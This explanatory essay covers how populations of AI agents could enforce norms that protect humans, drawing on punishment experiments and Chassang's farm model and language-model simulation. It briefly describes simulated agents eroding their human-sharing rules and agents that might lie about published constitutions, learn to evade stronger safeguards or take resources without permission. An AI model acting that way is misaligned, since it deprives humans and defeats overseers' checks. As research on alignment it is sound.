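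Where moralists and cooperator-punishers both remained, they earned the same and their shares fluctuated at random. No one was left who broke the norm or failed to punish violators, so a moralist's extra duties no longer affected its payoff. In one of these two runs, cooperator-punishers became more common towards the end. Ten meals are too few to tell whether they would have replaced the moralists, or whether compliers would have followed.

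### What models expect of bystanders

An agent can only apply a metanorm if it notices that somebody failed to punish. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) gave five models 30 short stories and 30 comic strips about everyday norms such as queueing and not littering. In some of them, a bystander scolded the violator and punished other bystanders for doing nothing. The models answered eight questions about each story, including whether anybody punished the non-punishers. Median accuracy was 95.8% on stories about plain violations and 75% on those with a metanorm. There were only five metanorm stories in each format. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now well behind the best, so current agents may do better.

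Recognising a metanorm in a story is also easier than inventing one. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a 2024 simulation by Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami in which language-model agents, through conversation, developed rules for punishing non-punishers.

Agents that learn about norms from human examples may not learn that bystanders have a duty to punish, because people often don't think they do. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, asked 871 people in an online survey how observers would and should react to 450 everyday violations. They use "metanorm" more broadly, for expectations about who reacts to a violation and how. "Do nothing" made up 22% of the responses for family and close friends, 38% for acquaintances and colleagues, and 60% for strangers. Where people expect a stranger to stay out of it, they have little reason to punish one who does. The survey didn't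 ask about punishing non-punishers, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the metanorm is weakest among strangers, such as Fehr and Fischbacher's anonymous onlookers.

Rai and colleagues gave six language models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the same scenarios as people. The models predicted sanctions in many cases where people expected none, and their predictions differed more from people's the more distant the observer was from the violator. When the question changed from what observers would do to what they should do, the models' answers shifted from gossip to confronting the violator, while people still preferred restraint. Rai and colleagues suggest that training text may contain more moral outrage than everyday tolerance, and that later training may reward models for condemning things outright. They didn't test either explanation.

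This wouldn't necessarily make the models good enforcers. They were predicting what human observers would do and didn't have to decide whether to give up anything themselves to punish someone. An agent that expects others to punish might follow the norm more carefully for fear of being fined. It might also leave the punishing to them, which would make it a complier.

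## Norms whose beneficiaries are outside the population

Moralists can keep a norm in force even if they gain nothing from it. Most other accounts of why groups punish assume that the group benefits from the norm, but a norm that protects humans may not benefit the agents.

In the ordinary version of the example, if all ten agents violate, each gains 3, loses 5.4 to the other nine violations and ends at −2.4. If all ten are enforcers, each ends at 0, so the norm makes every agent 2.4 better off. When the harm falls on humans instead, ten violators keep 3 each and ten enforcers still earn 0, so the norm makes every agent 3 worse off.

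| Group of ten | Payoff per agent, harm falls on agents | Payoff per agent, harm falls on humans | Humans' total loss when the harm falls on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All violators | −2.4 | 3 | 54 |
| All enforcers, or all compliers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chassang draws the same contrast with a 2003 model by Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson. In that model, punishment can spread because it keeps a group's members cooperating with each other, which makes the group more successful. In Chassang's farming economy, a farm that sends resources to humans has less to invest in expansion, so the norm slows a population's expansion even when every agent follows it.

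### Which remedies still work

Selection within a group works almost the same way in both versions. Enforcers and compliers suffer equally from any harm, so the gap between them is still what enforcers lose by fining. Violators do slightly worse relative to compliers when humans bear the harm. In the ordinary version, a violator avoids the 0.6 that its violation takes from everyone else, so fines must exceed 3.6 to leave it behind the compliers in its group. The threshold is 3 when humans bear the harm, though four enforcers are enough in both versions.

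Boyd and Richerson's moralists can therefore sustain either version of the norm. But general violation is also stable, because a lone enforcer among nine violators would lose 9 by fining them all, and each violator would still keep 2. Every agent would like to leave general violation in the ordinary version, but in the human-protecting version the agents are richest under it, so if enforcement collapsed, no agent would have a selfish reason to want it back.

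Remedies that rely on a shared benefit work less well. In the ordinary version of the problem, an enforcer that spends 1 on a fine gains 0.6 a round if the violator reforms, so it is ahead after two rounds, much like the punishers in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups. When the victims are human, the enforcer's only gain from the reform is not having to fine the same agent again.

Hobbes's solution, a sovereign that ends violations, also would not appeal to agents that harm only humans. Ten agents that harmed each other would all be better off under such a sovereign if it charged each of them less than 2.4, but ten that harmed only humans would be worse off even if it charged nothing.

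*Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* examines two ways costly punishment can evolve even though punishers earn less. Group selection requires groups with punishers to do better than groups without them, but they would do worse when the norm protects humans outside the population. Voluntary participation helps when members of a cooperating group earn more than agents that stay out, because cooperation can then restart after a collapse. A group that only refrains from harming humans produces nothing extra for its members, so agents would have no reason to join.

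### Paying agents to keep the norm

Humans could try to supply the missing benefit. Ten violators gain 30 between them and cost humans 54, so there is room for a deal. If humans paid 4 to each agent and all of them complied, each agent would have 4 instead of 3, and humans would lose 4 per agent instead of 5.4. Any payment between 3 and 5.4 leaves both sides better off than general violation. If each violation harmed humans by only 2, humans would pay at most 2 to prevent it and an agent would want at least 3, so no payment would suit both. In general, with g for the gain from a violation and H for the harm it does to humans, a payment T must satisfy

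g < T < H.

This calculation puts human losses and agents' gains in the same units, which is reasonable for stolen money but much less so for injuries or deaths. It also means paying agents not to do harm, which could encourage threats. Agents might exaggerate what they gain from violations in order to be paid more, or look for new ways to harm people so that humans would pay them not to.

The terms of payment matter as much as the amount. If every agent receives the money whatever it does, a violator collects it and still gains 3. If humans instead pay 4 only to agents that didn't violate, a complier earns more than a violator, even with no enforcers. But compliers receive the same 4 as enforcers. In the earlier group of eight enforcers, one complier and one violator, with the same base amount of 10, an enforcer now earns 13 and the complier 14. The number of enforcers per complier falls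 from 8 to 7.4 in the next round, compared with 7.2 without the payment. The decline is slower only because a loss of 1 is a smaller share of a higher income.

Losing the enforcers might not bother a developer while the payments continue, but if the payments lapse, or an agent finds a violation worth more than 4, there may be no fines left to deter it. Enforcers also reduce the payment needed to keep agents compliant. An agent with two enforcers among the other nine would gain only 1 from violating, so a payment slightly above 1 would be enough. No agent could then gain by violating alone, although the agents as a group would still be richer if they all violated.

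Humans could also tie the payments to how the whole group behaves. Suppose each agent receives 0.5 for every one of the other nine that doesn't violate. Each agent then receives 4.5 if nobody violates, and only the 3 from its own violation if everybody does. Enforcement that stops all violations now makes each agent 1.5 richer, and each violation costs the other nine 0.5 apiece, much as in the ordinary version. Remedies that rely on a shared benefit can therefore work again, but ordinary free riding also returns, since an agent's payment no longer depends on its own conduct. It would still take four enforcers among the other nine to make violating unprofitable, and compliers would each receive the 4.5 without fining anyone. To keep enforcers in the population, humans would have to pay for punishing, for instance with bounties.

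### What humans would need

Humans can pay only while they own something the agents value. If agents became more productive, they might also gain more from violations, and the payments would have to rise to match. Chassang imagines a future in which AI agents have replaced humans in all production and make most decisions about allocating resources. Humans there would have little to offer, because they would be living on what the agents sent them. Chassang contrasts this setting with a 2024 model by Ely and Szentes, in which humans remain in charge.

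Humans would also have to notice violations. If they detect a violation with probability p and then withhold the payment, a violator expects 3 + (1 − p)T, while an agent that keeps the norm receives T. Keeping the norm is better when

p × T > 3.

Since humans wouldn't pay more than 5.4, they would have to detect at least 56% of violations if there were no enforcers. That would be hard, because agents that violate for profit have good reason to hide it. With two enforcers that never missed a violation among the other nine agents, the required rate would fall to about 19%. Other agents may also see things that humans don't, which is a strong argument for keeping enforcers even where humans can pay. Payments tied to the group's conduct require less information, because humans only need to know how much harm occurred, not which agent caused it.

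Finally, humans must be able to withhold resources from agents. They can't do this if agents can take the resources without permission, or if people depend so heavily on the agents' work that losing it would hurt them more than the violation did. Withholding resources is a form of punishment, and it has its own free riders. A company that profits from an agent's work might prefer to let other companies cut the agent off when it harms strangers.

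### Punishing on behalf of somebody else

Without payments, a norm that protects humans depends on third-party punishment, because violations don't harm the agents that enforce it. Third parties punish less harshly than victims do. In an experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher, students who had received a share of someone else's money could punish either the person who had shared with them or the sharer in another pair. For every 10 points that the sharer fell short of an equal split, victims took away 13.6 points on average and third parties 6.2. Giving 10 points less therefore left the sharer worse off when the victim punished, but better off when a third party did.

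They found the same in a prisoner's dilemma. Two students had 10 points each and could keep them or pass them to the other, and the experimenters tripled any points passed. Keeping the points left a student 10 better off whatever the other did, but both did better if both passed than if both kept. The third-party figures below are for cases in which the other student had passed on the points.

| Punishment of a student who kept the points | By the victim or partner | By a third party |
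|---|---|---|
| Share of students who punished | 67% | 59% |
| Average amount spent on punishing | 8.4 | 3.1 |
| Average loss to the student who kept the points | 25.2 | 9.3 |

Third parties punished nearly as often but spent much less. They also spent a little punishing students who had passed on their points, so a student who kept the points ended up about 2.4 ahead overall.

Fehr and Fischbacher conclude that enforcing the norm would have taken more than one third party, and that real violations probably often have several witnesses. Carpenter and Matthews, in *Norm Enforcement*, also note that the weak deterrent could be an artifact of having a single third party, although their own earlier experiment also found that third parties punished less than victims. A single third party has nobody to leave the punishing to, so the experiments leave out second-order free riding. When there are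 several third parties, each can save money by waiting for the others to punish, so adding witnesses may not strengthen deterrence in proportion.

People other than Swiss students are also willing to punish on behalf of strangers. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* reports on 1,762 adults from 15 populations, who played a third-party game and a bargaining game. People in every population punished more as the split became more unequal, but some populations punished much more than others.

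It is less clear that third parties act for the victim's sake. Envy might be part of the explanation, since an onlooker with 50 points may resent somebody who has 100. It can't be the whole explanation, because in another of Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments about a fifth of onlookers punished pairs who had both kept their points and were poorer than the onlooker. In *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012) tested whether people punish to uphold a group's norms or to increase their own gains from cooperation. Wherever the two theories made different predictions, people behaved as the second one predicted. If people do punish for their own gain, those who punish on behalf of strangers in a laboratory may be acting out of a habit from everyday life, where the wrongdoer could be a future partner. Their behavior would then be weaker evidence that agents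 would enforce a norm when they had nothing to gain.

### When the victim is an outsider

In the Zurich experiments, the onlooker and the victim were both students in the same city. Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr tested what happens when the onlooker and the victim come from different groups. *Beware of the Others?* (2006), a blog post about their study, describes a third-party game in Papua New Guinea with members of two indigenous groups that were not hostile to each other. One player received 10 kina, a good day's wages, and decided how much to give to a recipient who had nothing. An onlooker with 5 kina could spend up to 2 of them on punishment, and each kina spent took 3 from the first player.

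| Players from the same group | Punishment of unequal splits |
|---|---|
| Giver, recipient and onlooker | Strong |
| Recipient and onlooker | Strongest |
| Giver and recipient | Much weaker |
| Giver and onlooker | Much weaker |

Onlookers mainly protected recipients from their own group. If AI agents saw each other as one group and humans as another, enforcing a norm that protects humans would match the last row, where the violator and the punisher share a group and the victim is an outsider. Givers in the experiment expected onlookers from their own group to be lenient, and gave less when the onlooker was from that group. The bias therefore led to more violations as well as milder punishment.

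Onlookers still punished to some extent in all four combinations, and more severely the less the giver shared. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people enforce norms less for outsiders, but still enforce them.

Later research largely agrees on how third parties treat victims but not on how they treat violators. According to *Impact of Social Identity Complexity in Unfair Events on Intergroup Bias*, many studies have found that third parties punish violators from their own group less harshly and give less compensation to victims from other groups. *The impact of group membership on punishment versus partner rejection* cites cases in which observers punished members of their own group more harshly, for example when they were very certain of guilt. This exception could help with AI agents, because their actions often leave detailed logs that can make guilt more certain. *Culture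 and group-functional punishment behaviour* suggests that the design of the game also matters, since experiments in which all players cooperate with each other have sometimes found harsher treatment of insiders.

One explanation for the bias is that people punish those who might harm them next. *The Influence of Social Relationships on Third-Party Punishment* argues that when an outsider harms a member of the observer's group, the observer feels threatened and punishes more. The observer feels less threatened when a member of their own group harms an outsider, because that is weak evidence of how the member would treat the observer. An AI agent that defrauds humans may likewise be a reliable partner for other agents. If agents that harmed humans also tended to cheat other agents, enforcers would have a self-interested reason to punish them.

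None of these experiments involved AI agents, which needn't divide the world into groups as people do. Developers might be able to train agents to protect humans first, but the training would have to counter any bias the agents had learned from human examples, and its effects would have to persist under selection.

### Laws against cruelty to animals

People enforce some norms that protect outsiders who can neither retaliate nor reward their protectors. Britain's Cruel Treatment of Cattle Act of 1822 made it an offence to mistreat cattle, horses and sheep, and many countries now have much broader animal cruelty laws. These laws look like a counterexample to the idea that a population won't keep enforcing a norm that protects only outsiders.

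Sympathy for animals explains why people wanted laws against cruelty, but somebody still had to enforce them. Richard Martin, the member of Parliament who sponsored the 1822 act, took some early offenders to court himself. In 1824 campaigners founded a society, later the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, to pay for inspectors and prosecutions. Its first secretary, Arthur Broome, went to prison for its debts in 1826. Today taxes and donations fund the salaries of the police officers and inspectors who enforce the laws, so an individual who enforces them no longer has to end up poorer than one who doesn't.

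Laws against animal cruelty may also protect people. Immanuel Kant argued that someone who is cruel to animals also becomes hard towards humans. People who believe this have a selfish reason to punish cruelty to animals. AI agents would likewise have a selfish reason to punish harm to humans if such harm were a sign of a dishonest trading partner.

Selection is also much weaker among people than it could be among AI agents. Someone who donates to an animal charity is slightly poorer than a neighbour who doesn't, but nobody replaces the donor with a copy of the neighbour. Companies that copied their most profitable agents would be doing something close to that.

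Finally, most people have little to gain from beating a dog, so even light penalties can outweigh the temptation. Protection is weaker where harming animals is profitable. Many American states exempt customary farming practices from their cruelty laws, and the US government doesn't apply the federal law on humane slaughter to chickens, which make up most of the land animals Americans kill for food. A norm that protects humans also has to prevent profitable harm, so the treatment of farm animals is a better guide to its prospects than the treatment of pets.

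## A model of AI agents that enforce sharing with humans

In *Interactive Alignment*, the economist Sylvain Chassang, of Princeton University, models a population of AI agents that would expand faster if it gave humans nothing. The norm requires agents to send part of what they produce to humans, who live on these transfers. An agent that keeps everything violates the norm, and other agents punish it by refusing to trade with it. Both sides then lose the goods they would have made together, so punishing a violator also hurts the punisher, much as enforcers in the group of ten have to pay for fines.

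### The farming economy

Half the farms grow barley and half grow hops, and making beer takes both. Each round, the model pairs every barley farm with a random hops farm. Each agent sees its partner's type and decides whether to trade. If both agree, each gets one unit of beer; otherwise, neither gets any. A farm that shares sends a fraction s of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. When a farm dies, another takes its place and passes on its own type. A farm's chance of taking that place is proportional to how much it invests.

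The main types are:

- A selfish farm keeps all its beer and trades with anybody. It is the violator.
- An altruist shares and trades with anybody, which makes it a complier.
- A simple enforcer shares, and refuses to trade with farms that don't.
- A norm enforcer shares, and refuses any farm that has dropped even one of its own rules, including this one.

Some farms fall between simple enforcers and norm enforcers. They apply a longer but finite chain of rules, such as refusing partners that trade with selfish farms. Chassang writes each type as a string of zeros and ones. The first digit records whether the farm shares. Each later digit except the last records whether the farm requires partners to have a one in the previous position. The last digit records whether the farm compares whole strings, as a norm enforcer does. A trade is worth 1 to an agent, and each breach by the partner subtracts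 more than 1, so the agent refuses a partner after a single breach.

Suppose 80% of farms are simple enforcers, 10% are altruists and 10% are selfish, and farms that share give away half their beer. A simple enforcer trades with 90% of the farms it meets and invests half its beer, so it invests 0.45 on average. An altruist trades with everyone and invests 0.5, so altruists grow faster than simple enforcers, as in the usual second-order free-rider problem. If the 80% are norm enforcers instead, they also refuse to trade with altruists. A norm enforcer then invests 0.4 on average, a selfish farm 0.2 and an altruist 0.1.

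### Which populations resist a few newcomers

Chassang proves that a chain of rules that stops at some fixed level can't be evolutionarily stable. As with metanorms, nobody enforces the highest rule. A farm that drops it loses no partners and may gain some. Farms then drop the lower rules in turn, ending with sharing itself. But an all-selfish population is stable. A newcomer that shares can invest at most 1 − s, while the selfish farms invest 1. A newcomer that keeps its beer but refuses selfish partners has nobody to trade with.

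A population of norm enforcers is stable as well. If newcomers make up a share ε of the farms, a norm enforcer invests (1 − s)(1 − ε). The newcomers can trade only with each other, so each invests at most ε. They die out as long as

ε < (1 − s) ÷ (2 − s),

which is one third when farms share half their beer.

This also removes the drift that weakens ordinary metanorms when nobody violates the norm. Norm enforcers read their partner's rules before every trade, so they can exclude an altruist even if no selfish farm has appeared for a thousand rounds.

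### Stability when newcomers keep arriving

Evolutionary stability means that a very large population can resist one small group of newcomers. In a finite population where agents keep changing type at random, a second group may arrive before selection has removed the first, or a single newcomer may spread by chance. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, found that this kind of ongoing mutation drastically reduces the number of equilibria that last.

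Stochastic stability describes where such a population spends its time in the very long run. Suppose a population can settle into either of two states, and chance dislodges it from the first about once in a thousand rounds and from the second about once in a million. It will spend 99.9% of its time in the second, even though both states look steady over short periods. A state is stochastically stable if its share of the time doesn't shrink to zero as mutations become rarer and rarer.

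### Why enforcers do badly in a minority

Chassang applies this test first to a population of N farms with only two types, selfish farms and enforcers. There are no altruists to refuse, so it makes no difference whether the enforcers are simple enforcers or norm enforcers. Each type ends up trading only with itself. If enforcers make up a share p of the farms, then on average

an enforcer invests (1 − s) × p, and

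a selfish farm invests 1 − p.

Enforcers grow faster only when

p > 1 ÷ (2 − s).

Selection favours enforcers that give away half their beer only if they have more than two thirds of the farms. Selection therefore leads to an all-selfish population from two thirds of the range of possible starting shares, and to an all-enforcer population from the other third. These two parts of the range are called the states' basins of attraction.

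Being in the minority also hurts enforcers more than it hurts selfish farms. An enforcer in a minority refuses most of the partners it meets, so it makes little beer, and it gives away half of that. When 20% of the farms are enforcers, each invests 0.1, an eighth of a selfish farm's 0.8. When 20% are selfish, each invests 0.2, half of an enforcer's 0.4.

To find the long-run result, Chassang replaces one farm at a time and calculates the probability that the descendants of a single newcomer take over the whole population. It is

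(2 − s)^−(N − 1) for a selfish farm among enforcers, and

((1 − s) ÷ (2 − s))^(N − 1) for an enforcer among selfish farms.

If mutations in the two directions are equally likely, the share of time that the population spends in the all-enforcer state approaches

(1 − s)^(N − 1) ÷ (1 + (1 − s)^(N − 1))

as mutations become rarer. With 30 farms that share half their beer, a lone selfish farm has about 1 chance in 128,000 of taking over. A lone enforcer has about 1 in 69 trillion. Enforcers would therefore hold the population for only about one round in 537 million.

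The formula also shows how much depends on the size of the transfer and of the population.

| Long-run share of time with all enforcers | 10 farms | 30 farms | 100 farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farms share 1% | 47.7% | 42.8% | 27.0% |
| Farms share 10% | 27.9% | 4.5% | 0.003% |
| Farms share 50% | 0.2% | almost none | almost none |

A norm that required the agents to give up very little could thus survive for long periods, at least in small populations. A norm that required large transfers would be much less likely to last, and a bigger population wouldn't improve its chances.

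But the enforcers may last a very long time. Suppose each of the 30 farms has a one-in-a-million chance of changing type each time a farm is replaced. A population of enforcers that share half their beer would then last for about 4.3 billion replacements on average, or roughly 135 years at one replacement per second, which might be long enough for a developer. The enforcers are in more danger when farms change type often, because several selfish farms can appear together and push the enforcers below two thirds of the population without the selfish farms having to spread first.

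### Enforcers that wait for a majority

Chassang's remedy is the pragmatic norm enforcer, whose behaviour depends on p, the share of farms that are of its own type. Its behaviour changes at three thresholds, p₁ < p₂ < p₃.

- Below p₁ it behaves like a selfish farm, trading with everybody and sharing nothing.
- Between p₁ and p₂ it trades only with its own type but still shares nothing.
- Above p₂ it also starts to share, reaching the full fraction s at p₃.

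This type is stochastically stable against selfish farms if

p₂ ≥ p₁ ≥ 1/2 and p₂ ≥ 1 ÷ (2 − s).

Under these conditions, as mutations become rarer, the population spends at least half its time with pragmatic enforcers on every farm, for any N. The first condition delays refusals until pragmatic enforcers have at least as many available partners as selfish farms do. The second delays sharing until pragmatic enforcers have enough resources to share. As a result, a pragmatic enforcer never invests less than a selfish farm.

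Chassang's computations use 30 farms, a full share of one half, and thresholds of 50%, 85% and 95%. Both conditions hold, since 85% is above the two thirds that the second condition requires. The table compares investment per farm when selfish farms face norm enforcers and when they face pragmatic ones.

| Enforcers' share of farms | Norm enforcer | Selfish farm facing norm enforcers | Pragmatic enforcer | Selfish farm facing pragmatic enforcers |
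|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 96% | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.04 |

In the two-type model, the pragmatic enforcers' probability of losing a farm divided by their probability of gaining one equals a selfish farm's investment divided by a pragmatic enforcer's. Multiplying these ratios over every possible mix, from 1 pragmatic farm to 29, gives a number R. The long-run share of time in the all-pragmatic state is 1 ÷ (1 + R). Even if the pragmatic enforcers gave away the full half as soon as they passed 85%, R would be about 0.0000002, and they would hold every farm more than 99.9999% of the time, far above the guaranteed half. A lone pragmatic enforcer has about a 5% chance of taking over a selfish population, while a lone selfish farm has at most about a 1 in 90 million chance of taking over a pragmatic one.

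The drawback of this resilience is that humans receive nothing from pragmatic enforcers until those enforcers hold 85% of the farms. Chassang argues that a principle agents apply only when they can survive doing so may last longer than one they follow unconditionally until competitors replace them. That is a reasonable argument for a company's environmental policy, but it is less comforting for people who depend on the beer, because they would have to survive until the pragmatic enforcers recovered. When pragmatic enforcers hold 15 or fewer of the 30 farms, they invest exactly as much as selfish agents, so the early part of a recovery would depend on luck.

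### Adding compliers

The two-type proof leaves out the second-order free rider, so Chassang adds altruists and computes the long-run mix numerically, again with 30 farms but replacing 12 at a time. An enforcer turns into an altruist with probability ε, and an altruist turns into a selfish farm with the same probability. An enforcer turns directly into a selfish farm with probability ε². Each change is as likely as its reverse. Enforcement can therefore decay in two small steps, first from enforcer to altruist and then from altruist to selfish farm.

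The results resemble those of the two-type model. When mutations are rare, simple enforcers and norm enforcers have little weight in the long run, and pragmatic enforcers do much better. Once pragmatic enforcers are in the majority, they refuse altruists as well as selfish farms, so compliers can't free-ride on their enforcement. This answer to second-order free riding comes from a computation for particular parameters, and there is no general proof for three types.

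The measure in these computations also makes pragmatic enforcement look better than it is, because it counts every farm that isn't selfish, whether or not the farm is currently sharing. A population with 80% pragmatic enforcers and 20% selfish farms would count as 80% aligned, although humans would receive nothing with the threshold at 85%.

### Farms run by language models

Chassang also had language-model agents run the farms. Each farm had a "constitution", a list of up to ten plain-language rules that was also its only memory from one round to the next. In each run, 100 farms started with the same constitution and played 100 rounds. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made all the decisions, including which seeds to plant, and could read the partner's rules before each trade. Forty farms died every round, and each replacement inherited the constitution of the farm that won it.

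Under the altruist constitution, farms had to return at least half their beer to humans and avoid rotten seeds. Simple enforcers also had to reject partners that didn't commit to returning at least 40%, and norm enforcers had to reject partners that weren't selective about their own partners. In the pragmatic version, which differed somewhat from the theory, farms returned half when their partner was committed to sharing and 30% when it wasn't. They applied all their trading restrictions only if farms had returned more than 40% on average in the previous round. Otherwise, they required only that a partner return something.

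| Starting constitution | Share of beer returned | Total beer returned | Total beer produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99.1% |
| Simple enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 91.8% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76.3% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 76.5% |

These are averages over ten runs for each constitution. Norm enforcers returned a larger share than simple enforcers but hardly any more beer, because they refused so many trades that production fell. Pragmatic enforcers refused about as many trades but still gave humans around a quarter more beer than either other group. Pragmatic enforcers also ranked first in ten runs per constitution with the open-weights model Qwen3-8B, and in single runs with gpt-5-mini under two different methods of rewriting rules. The advantage of norm enforcers over simple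 enforcers is less certain, because it reversed in one of the gpt-5-mini comparisons.

Sharing declined under every constitution. In the last 20 rounds, farms that had started as altruists, simple enforcers or norm enforcers returned only about 6% of their beer. Pragmatic enforcers shared more than the others throughout. Farms weakened the sharing rule, attached conditions to it, or crowded it out with notes on growth and seed yields, but they rarely became openly selfish. The agents were still refusing to trade with each other after they had mostly stopped giving humans anything.

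Much of the decline might have happened without any selection. Each round, every farm had a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one of its ten rule slots from scratch. If all slots were equally likely to be rewritten, the sharing rule had a 2.5% chance of disappearing each round, and only about 8% of the original sharing rules would have survived 100 rounds even if every farm had expanded equally. This is only a rough estimate, because a rewrite could also bring sharing back and the farms revised their whole constitution every round. Still, it makes the low level of sharing at the end weak evidence about competition between farms. The differences between constitutions are better evidence, because every constitution went through the same rewriting process.

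Chassang chose high rates of death and rewriting to reduce the computing the simulations needed. Chassang also suspects that the theory is too optimistic in assuming equal mutation rates, since there are many ways to weaken a sharing rule and few ways to restore it. In the two-type model with very rare mutations, this imbalance hardly matters for pragmatic enforcers. Even if farms lost the rule a million times as often as they regained it, pragmatic enforcers would hold all 30 farms at least 83% of the time. The imbalance does more damage when mutations are frequent, because selection can't remove one weakened rule before the next appears.

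### Who meets whom, and who can tell

Random pairing does a lot of the work in the model. A refusal only hurts selfish farms because they rarely meet each other while they are rare. If they could find each other, so that a selfish farm's partner was also selfish with probability r, each would invest r while norm enforcers invested about 1 − s. Selfish newcomers would then spread whenever

r > 1 − s.

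If half the beer goes to humans, they would only have to meet each other more than half the time. Agents that can search for trading partners could probably do that. Better matching wouldn't rescue a minority of norm enforcers, because even if they traded only with each other, they would invest 1 − s while the selfish farms would invest 1.

Chassang identifies the visibility of constitutions as the main assumption for further work to address. Suppose norm enforcers recognise a selfish farm with probability q and never refuse each other by mistake. A rare selfish farm then invests about 1 − q, so enforcers stay ahead only if q is greater than s, the fraction of their beer they share. Enforcers that shared half their beer could miss almost half of the selfish farms and still stay ahead. But an agent that kept its beer despite a constitution requiring it to share would pass every inspection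 of its rules, and would invest 1 while honest farms invested 0.5.

Published rules therefore aren't enough. Chassang points out that Anthropic has given significant details about the constitution of its Claude models, but that outsiders would find it hard to check whether a model applies it to each important decision. A full check might also reveal trade secrets. Agents could instead judge each other by their actions, but this works poorly for pragmatic enforcers, because in a minority they act exactly like selfish farms. They would also struggle to know when they had reached the 50% at which refusals should begin. The simulated farms used the average amount returned to humans as their signal, but in the theoretical version nobody shares until 85%, so that average would stay at zero until then. The simulated farms avoided this problem by giving 30% even in rounds with unpromising partners,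 which gives up part of the advantage that the proof depends on.

The economy must also stay decentralised. An agent that can grow both barley and hops doesn't need partners, so others can't punish it by refusing to work with it. Chassang accepts that enforcement by the population can't work once production is heavily concentrated, but argues that a few companies could supply most of the underlying models without concentrating production, as long as many separate agents used them.

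Chassang presents the model as describing a speculative, distant future, and compares agents with bacteria and insurgents to suggest further research. Low doses of antibiotics favour resistant bacteria, and agents might similarly learn from weak safeguards how to get round stronger ones. Insurgents depend on staying hidden among civilians, which makes information from civilians valuable. Developers could likewise train agents to notice violations, keep the evidence and report it to humans. The proofs and simulations don't use either comparison, so neither adds to the evidence for pragmatic enforcement.

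That evidence comes from one paper, which Chassang revised in October 2026. Nobody appears to have published a reply to it. The two-type proofs are short enough to check by hand, so independent repetition matters more for the simulations, especially with slower rewriting and with agents that can lie about their rules.

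## Punishment pools and institutions

The enforcers described so far, from Fehr and Gächter's students to Chassang's farms, each decide for themselves whether to punish. They could instead pay an institution to do it. In pool punishment, members pay into a fund before anyone has violated the norm, and the institution uses the fund to fine violators. In some versions it also fines members that haven't paid. Similarly, a town that hires a sheriff pays a salary even in a year without crime.

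Suppose the group of ten agents sets up a pool. Each payer gives up 0.5 a round, which adds 0.5 to every fine. The table shows what one agent earns when the other nine all pay.

| What the agent does | Pool fines only violators | Pool also fines non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the norm and pays | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Keeps the norm but doesn't pay | 0 | −4.5 |
| Violates the norm | −1.5 | −1.5 |

If the pool does not fine the complier, the complier ends 0.5 ahead of each payer, and compliers spread as they did under peer punishment. In a group of nine payers and one complier, with the usual base amount of 10, the number of payers per complier falls from 9 to 8.55 in the next round. If the pool fines the complier 4.5, this ratio rises to 15.5.

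Payers gain on compliers here even when nobody has violated the norm. Under peer punishment, even moralists have nobody to fine in rounds without violations. Payments to a pool are due every round, so the accounts show who missed one. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (Perc, 2012) treats this as an important advantage of collecting the money in advance. It removes the drift that reduced the number of enforcers when there were no violations, and a developer wouldn't need to stage violations to find the compliers.

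A single fee also cuts short the regress that arises with metanorms. The same fee of 0.5 funds fines on both violators and compliers who don't pay for enforcement, so a payer can't fine only the violators, as a lenient enforcer does.

The two fines have to be set together, though. In the last column of the table, the complier ends at −4.5 and the violator at −1.5, so an agent that has decided not to pay does better if it also harms humans. The pool could charge violators both fines, leaving them at −6, or it could lower the fine for non-payment. In this example, any fine for non-payment between 0.5 and 1.5 leaves payers better off than compliers, and compliers better off than violators.

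When violations are rare, a pool contributor also loses more than a peer enforcer. With one violation every ten rounds, the contributor loses 0.5 a round, compared with an average of 0.1 for an enforcer in the peer version.

### Choosing between peers and a pool

According to Perc, the first experiment on punishment in a public goods game used a pool. The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi published it in 1986 as *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good*. The mathematician Karl Sigmund writes that Yamagishi and later experimenters had players pay into a punishment fund before the game, and free riders then paid a fine.

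*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, a 2010 paper by Sigmund and colleagues, models peer and pool punishment in a game where players can cooperate, free-ride, punish as individuals, pay into a punishment pool, or stay out for a small, secure income. Second-order fines make little difference to peer punishment, but without them players hardly use the pool, and they use peer punishment more when both systems are available. With second-order fines, the pool prevails, although average income falls because everybody keeps paying for it.

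*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) tested these predictions on 100 people in groups of five. In each round, a player could stay out and receive €0.40, or join a shared project. Those who joined could contribute €0.50, which the experimenters multiplied by 3.1 and divided among everyone who had joined. A peer punisher paid €0.50 per free rider to fine each one €1. A pool punisher paid a flat €0.50 to the "police" before seeing who had contributed, and each free rider then lost €1 for every pool punisher. After ten of the 25 rounds, the experimenters extended the same fines to players who contributed but didn't punish.

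In groups that had only the pool, few players paid into it until the second-order fines began. After that, a majority paid in 83% of the last ten rounds. In groups that had both systems, a majority paid into the pool in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and no round had three of the five players using peer punishment.

Players kept paying because anyone who stopped while the other four paid would save €0.50 but lose €4. But the pool left them poorer, and groups that had only the pool lost about a third of their income when second-order fines began. Five players who all cooperated without paying for any punishment would have earned €1.05 each. If all five also paid into the pool, they earned €0.55 each, only €0.15 more than if they had stayed out of the game.

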